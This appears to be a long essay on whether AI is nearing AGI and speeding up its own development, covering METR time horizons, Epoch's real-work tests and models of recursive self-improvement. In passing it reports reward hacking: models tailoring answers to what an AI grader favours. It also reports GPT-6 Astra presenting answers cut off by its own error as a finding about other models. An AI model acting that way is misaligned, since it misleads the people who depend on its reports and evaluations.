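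The economist Tyler Cowen objects to drastic measures on more general grounds. In a 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, so detailed predictions of doom deserve little trust. He also preferred that America develop the technology before China. By this reasoning, a ban on recursive self-improvement would cause a sure loss to prevent a harm that nobody can estimate. But the same unpredictability means that nobody can be confident that full speed is safe.

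Huang opposes any slowdown. He wants the United States to go "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He distinguishes real faults, which engineers can trace and fix using isolated test environments and independent audits, from predictions of the end of civilisation, which he thinks have no scientific basis. He also cites past alarming predictions that did not come true on time, such as that AI would replace radiologists and that it would quickly write 90% of code. The radiologist example supports his case, but the forecast about code looks more late than wrong, now that AI influences almost all code at Google.

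Huang's distinction between faults and doomsday is useful, but some faults are evidence about larger dangers. His argument also relies on separating self-improvement inside the laboratory from the finished product, which gets strict checks before release. Those checks would have to come much earlier to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Huang said in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, then told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

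Leaving AI unregulated could concentrate power too. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and if one of them automates its research first, it could get far ahead of the rest. Governments can reduce the burden on small firms by applying the rules only to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power. That would protect start-ups that build on existing models, but it would not help new companies trying to build frontier models, where entrenchment is most worrying.

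### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on the day the plan was published, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. The subscribers also cite the July statement by AI company employees as an early sign of coordination. They argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

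The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not oppose regulation, or the companies asking for an exemption from antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

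In 1978 the US Supreme Court set a precedent for rejecting safety as a defence when it ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Courts have good reason to be strict, since companies that agree to compete less also save money, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether safety or savings came first.

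But the subscribers also have to prove that there was an agreement. Three executives praised a rival's essay on the day it appeared, which doesn't clearly show that they agreed to anything with him, and Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI can let in evaluators or delay its own models without one, but agreeing with rivals on a common pace would be riskier.

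SpaceXAI tried to get out of the case by invoking arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

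The same four companies, along with Meta, now face a suit with the opposite aim. On 12 November, four non-profits asked a California state court to stop them from developing or deploying any new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A law that set the same limits for every developer would largely answer the subscribers' objection to private agreements, but Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

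## Do the measured gains show general ability?

Amodei's forecast relies on AI improving at about the same rate in every kind of intellectual work. But the clearest evidence of progress comes from software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Tests of work that needs judgement are fewer and smaller, and models do worse on them. If models' judgement is only a year or two behind their coding and mathematics, the recent gains are good evidence that AGI is near. But if judgement depends on something that practice at coding and mathematics doesn't teach, AI could keep setting records in those two fields for years without reaching AGI.

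### How METR measures time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure, which puts models released years apart on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this because new models soon get nearly full marks.

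METR starts by timing people. The tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark, and the people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

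p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β).

METR's February 2026 time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, imply a very gentle slope (a β of about 0.53). On the same curve, Opus 4.6 would reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less. This supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and the graph doesn't address reliability. But the three-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR avoids publishing such numbers. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

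An AI with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt would therefore not have fixed many of its failures.

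### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The figures below come from Kwa and colleagues, METR and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR has changed its set of tasks, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
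| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. METR (2026) found that it had, estimating a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days on a larger set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the old set. Four months is a more cautious round number for the doubling time.

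The table lists 12 hours for Opus 4.6, not 14.5, because Lee uses METR's estimate from after it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The correction is small compared with the margin of error, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest. According to Lee, METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy. With Mythos Preview, METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. The Decoder reported that the tasks could still show that a future model was much more capable, but that METR didn't consider such measurements robust enough to extrapolate from.

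METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR happened to hire consistently fast or slow people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

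Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the acceleration in 2024 may have been an artefact of the measure. That can't explain the growth since, because above 30 minutes the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes.

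### How far away is a month of work?

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, an AI needs

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

doublings to reach it. That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 24 months if it returns to doubling every seven. METR published the Mythos reading in May 2026, so the dates are July 2027 and May 2028. For 80% success the starting point is about 4 hours, a figure given by the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That leaves 5.4 doublings, and the dates become early 2028 and mid-2029. An error of the size that ErnestScribbler describes would shift any of these by five to eight months.

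None of these figures gives a date for AGI. The first problem is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster, perhaps by ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. An AI that can do a 16-hour task from METR's collection might therefore save an engineer who knows the code only an hour or two.

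The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences: a program scores every task, the AI never works with or against anyone else, and it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource or face heavy penalties for a mistake. AI did substantially worse when METR staff judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. AGI would also have to cover nearly all intellectual work, but METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work.

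Finally, nobody knows what time horizon AGI would need. A one-month horizon might be plenty for an AI that writes software but far too short for one that runs a department. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025, arguing that the METR study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has been faster since then, so the case against those forecasts is now weaker.

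In November 2026 METR responded to some of these problems with a new set of tests of abilities useful for AI research, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

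### The mathematics of 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit on METR's scale because no human had ever completed the task, though mathematicians had been trying since 1859. The proof came from a general-purpose model, and it is the strongest single piece of evidence that AI can do original intellectual work of the highest difficulty.

Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to say how much of the proof Claude could have found alone. OpenAI's results from October are more informative about that. Its unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026). The model was working on research problems,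 and a mathematician who made progress on even a few of them in a year would have done well.

Other results suggest that the ability isn't confined to proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them with little human help. It also controlled robots better than earlier Claude models on tasks it had never explicitly trained for, and in a simulated test with a two-armed robot it beat most systems built specifically for robotics. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called it "jagged AGI". These results are good evidence that skills transfer from one field to another, but weaker evidence about judgement, since a simulator can check whether the robot completed its task.

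A simple calculation shows how much a reliable check is worth. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right in 1% of its attempts. If a program can recognise a correct answer, 500 attempts will produce one about 99% of the time. Now suppose that a fallible judge replaces the program and accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

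and further attempts don't raise it. Training runs into the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge accepts, so in this example about five of every six rewards would go to wrong answers. If the model finds out what the judge likes, the proportion gets worse.

People make roughly this complaint about the newest models. thezvi gives the example of GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to aim for what an AI grader will like. METR's test with philosophical arguments is also discouraging, because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones can't reliably grade its own practice. Even people can't check some kinds of work quickly. For example, a company that chooses a new research direction may wait a year or more to learn whether the choice was good.

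### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, which runs some of the benchmarks that models keep mastering, wanted to know whether the same models could replace its staff. In a small first test early in 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks. It failed them all, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch tried again with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. A model had to gather the background, use the tools and produce the finished work. Staff then marked the work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

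*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes mistakes that are more revealing than the scores. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to learn from, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. A competent employee would probably notice either error on looking at the result.

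In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

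No model passed any of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch chose them. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unready. Epoch is also one small organisation that does unusual work, and its staff marked AI on their own jobs.

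A model that averages 82% may also be closer to completing whole tasks than that score suggests, or further away. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently, going from 65% to 82% on each raises its chance of meeting all ten from about 1% to 14%. At 95%, the chance would be about 60%. Models would then complete almost no whole tasks for a long time before starting to complete many in quick succession. But Hong and colleagues point out that models may be earning the easy points first. If the remaining 18% consists mainly of noticing what matters, gaining it could take longer than gaining the first 82%.

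Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. So the benchmarks mostly don't measure whatever causes the difference in office work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in a few weeks while OpenAI's gained nothing, at a time when both companies' models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

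Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' authors rejected the agents' work. They knew the questions well but may have favoured their own way of answering them, and two papers is a tiny sample. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in late 2025 and under 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Both figures predate the models Epoch tested in the autumn.

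### Is real work catching up?

Both sides accept that AI does worse on messy work than on METR's tasks, but the date of AGI depends on how that gap changes. If AI's horizon on messy work is 32 times shorter but also doubles every four months, it stays five doublings, or 20 months, behind. If it doubles half as fast, the gap widens from 32 times to about 180 times by the time METR's horizon has grown another 32-fold.

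METR found exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels but with similar growth rates, which suggests that the lag between fields is constant. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap may exist because METR timed people who were new to the work. If insiders are ten times faster than newcomers, that would account for most of it.

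TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, and these figures support both sides. The last two rows below are estimates made by drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates. They are rough, especially the 80% row, which extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

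| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without getting much more dependable at short ones. The growth in the 50% horizon is a reason to expect AI systems that can do research soon, but the small change in the 80% horizon raises the question of who will check their work. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve.

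The same data suggest that agents' success doesn't depend only on how easily their work can be checked. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, even though a computer can test software far more easily than a memo. Such software has to fit into a huge existing system that the agent doesn't know well, so a lack of context may do as much harm as a lack of clear answers. If so, access to a company's records and an ability to learn on the job would help a great deal. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test of such learning, in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

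### Will judgement follow?

Gains on checkable tasks don't automatically carry over to judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence of this, as is an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but designs tests that METR's staff can't use. A forecaster who derives a date for AGI from METR's curve, or from the year's progress in mathematics, is assuming that the gains carry over, which is in doubt. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez applies the same limit to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, saying that it holds at least for tasks that are easy to measure.

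But AI is getting better at open-ended work, and nothing here indicates that such work needs the new kind of AI LeCun wants to build. Fable 5.2's score suggests that Anthropic has found ways to train for some of what Epoch's staff do, using broadly the same methods as other developers. Epoch has already handed one small task over to AI. Judgement will most likely improve later than mathematical ability, and unevenly, as developers find ways to test and reward it in one kind of work after another. A lag of one to several years would fit the evidence. That makes AGI by the end of 2027 look less likely than the mathematics alone would suggest, but it gives little support to the view that AGI is decades away.

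Another famous theorem would hardly change this judgement. Much stronger evidence would be METR's staff adopting a test that an AI had designed, or a model meeting Epoch's standard on tasks that Epoch wrote after the model's training had finished. If several companies' models did that during 2027, and the 80% horizon on real work began to double as quickly as the 50% horizon, the lag would look short. Steady improvement at Epoch's board game would also suggest a short lag, because it would mean that models can learn a job by doing it.

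The opposite view would be stronger if mathematics and coding kept advancing through 2027 while scores on real work stalled at every company, or if progress came only where developers had built a special checker for the task and did not extend beyond what the checker covered. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks in METR's update, and that researchers need to do much more work of this kind. The existing tests are too small to settle the question, and Epoch's has just 11 tasks.

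A long lag would delay AGI but not every danger. Hacking is one skill that AI can practise millions of times with a reliable check, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't. Much of AI research is similar. A researcher can measure within days whether a change to the training method reduces a model's error, although deciding which changes to try takes judgement.

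## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI could speed up its own development long before it could run an office, because a computer can check much of AI research. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would cause an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers think today's use of AI in research looks like the early stages of such an explosion, while others see only people working with better tools.

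AI is probably speeding up research a good deal, at least at Anthropic. It is much less clear whether the speedup will keep growing by itself, or whether it extends to the judgement that research needs.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much AI had contributed. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and the company's own surveys. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

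The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models matter a lot to this result. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a change in the underlying rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October.

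METR also drew conclusions that go beyond what it measured. For example, it guessed that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, a figure that Lifland and colleagues quote.

| What METR reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | Company records, which left METR confident |
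| Staff with the best internal model feel about 12 times as productive | Informal Slack polls and interviews |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Judgement of most of the METR staff involved |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% | Judgement |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | Judgement, which changed several times as more data came in |

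The 80% figure is the hardest of these to check, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without AI. METR ruled out a faster build-up of training compute as an explanation, but thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. A good new idea can also produce an acceleration of this size. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, when AI wasn't doing much research. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so its result isn't just that earlier acceleration counted again, but another idea as good as reasoning models could be mistaken for AI speeding up research.

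METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects.

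### What Anthropic removed

METR's full assessment was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Some of the most important conclusions did depend on it.

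Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended withholding the exact causes of the speedup in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing them would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. This argument is reasonable, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the public to decide how fast AI should advance, because it justifies more secrecy when the cause of an acceleration is more alarming.

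METR warns in its summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

There is some reason to trust that judgement. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and said the public one understated the acceleration. The result also surprised METR's team, who hadn't expected a substantial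 acceleration. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, DeepMind said it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research. This assessment covers only one company.

### Trials with programmers

METR had earlier tried to measure AI's effect on productivity with an experiment. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

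METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by an estimated 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial unreliable. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours but a person 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave the developers most attached to their AI tools less reason to work without them.

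Suppose, for example, that AI saves a developer 10% of the time on 70 hours of work and 80% on another 30 hours. If the developer submits only the tasks in the first group to the trial, the measured saving is 10%, but the true saving over all 100 hours is 31%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and says they are only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement since early 2025.

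So the best-designed evidence is also the oldest, and none of it covers the agents that Anthropic's researchers now use. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly &gt;2x*, worked out what this might mean for research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, started with a simple model in which researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else improves, each researcher's total output rises by

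U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, U is about 2.8. Kwa found that letting researchers shift time between coding and other work hardly changes U. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers will spend fewer hours coding, so AI must make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. They spend the freed hours thinking, and U is 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will code for most of the day, so AI only has to make coding about five times faster to produce the same amount, and U is 2.9.

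The estimate is more sensitive to β, which Kwa based on what the people he asked found reasonable. If coding took only 30% of a researcher's time, U would be about 1.9. The code may also be worth less than it used to be, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing and people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Allowing for such problems, he put the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5.

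As another reason for caution, METR's *Notes* cite a March test in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's figure, which counts only code the company accepted, but acceptance doesn't show that a change advanced the research.

Staff give much higher numbers. The 12-fold average that Anthropic employees reported this autumn was double their average from a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The new figures come from informal polls, so they deserve at least as much suspicion. The doubling may be more informative than the level, because people who consistently exaggerate can still notice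 that a new tool is better than the last one.

People and AI together may be speeding up research even though AI achieves little alone. In July METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, mostly on ideas that fail. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. These models were weaker than the ones Anthropic now has internally, but Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mainly helps researchers and doesn't yet do much research independently.

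Anthropic similarly said in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published something that Anthropic hasn't, a record of how well its models predict text before they receive any further training. Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the figures as log-perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of n pieces, log-perplexity is

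ℓ = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Then e^(−ℓ) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right answer. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
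| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes on this measure matter, because only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that could solve famous open problems. Pachocki notes that progress on the measure accelerated steeply in 2026.

The acceleration looks so steep partly because scores had barely improved beforehand. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but almost entirely through reasoning and later training, which this measure leaves out. A company that returns to a neglected part of its work may make fast progress there while its overall progress speeds up much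 less.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little suitable test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would make progress in the earlier period look slower than it was. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. A change made in 2024 also would not explain a steep fall in 2026.

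Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR's guess about Anthropic is quite different. Both could be right, since the companies differ and a big pretraining run depends on decisions made long before it. But OpenAI's record shows that a lab can accelerate sharply in a year of heavy AI use without AI being the main reason. Pachocki adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and that a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

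### When a speedup feeds itself

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, the pace might then keep rising, stay at the new level or fall back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) introduces the kind of model economists use to study this, in which better AI adds to research effort while further progress gets harder.

Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, E its total research effort and g the yearly growth rate of A. A simple version of the model is

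g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually less than 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (unrelated to Kwa's β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Better AI also adds to the effort. If a 1% improvement in A raises E by s%, then E grows as A^s, and the equation becomes

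g = c × A^(sλ − β)

Growth speeds up if sλ is greater than β, slows down if sλ is smaller, and stays exponential if the two are equal. The simplest equation for an explosion, dA/dt = kA², is the extreme case in which sλ − β equals 1.

Nobody knows the true values at an AI company, but invented ones show how much the threshold matters. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and A takes six months to double the first time.

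| Strength of feedback, s | sλ − β | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (AI does part of the research) | −0.2 | 6.9 months | 10 years |
| 2/3 | 0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 (AI does practically all of it) | 0.2 | 5.2 months | 2 years 11 months |

The second doubling takes between five and seven months in every row, but ten doublings take more than three times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. The last row also implies infinitely many doublings within about 46 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

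A company can accelerate for a while even below the threshold. With these numbers, if AI doubles research effort once and nothing else changes, growth is about 1.5 times faster at first. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, and is back to its old rate by the time A has risen 2.8-fold. Hiring more people or buying more chips can hide the decline. The feedback also strengthens as AI takes over more of the work, so a company could be below the threshold today and above it in a year.

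METR's finding is therefore compatible with every row of the table. It is evidence that s is above zero and probably rising, but one year of faster progress can't show whether sλ is greater than β. Several generations of models, each taking less time than the last without a matching increase in chips or staff, would be much better evidence. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it looked for strongly diminishing returns and didn't find them.

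Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the feedback is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. It acknowledges that coding assistants are abruptly changing research jobs and making very hard technical problems approachable. Someone can accept all of that and still expect β to dominate in the model.

### The limit on experiments

The best-known objection to a runaway loop is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Without enough chips, even a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

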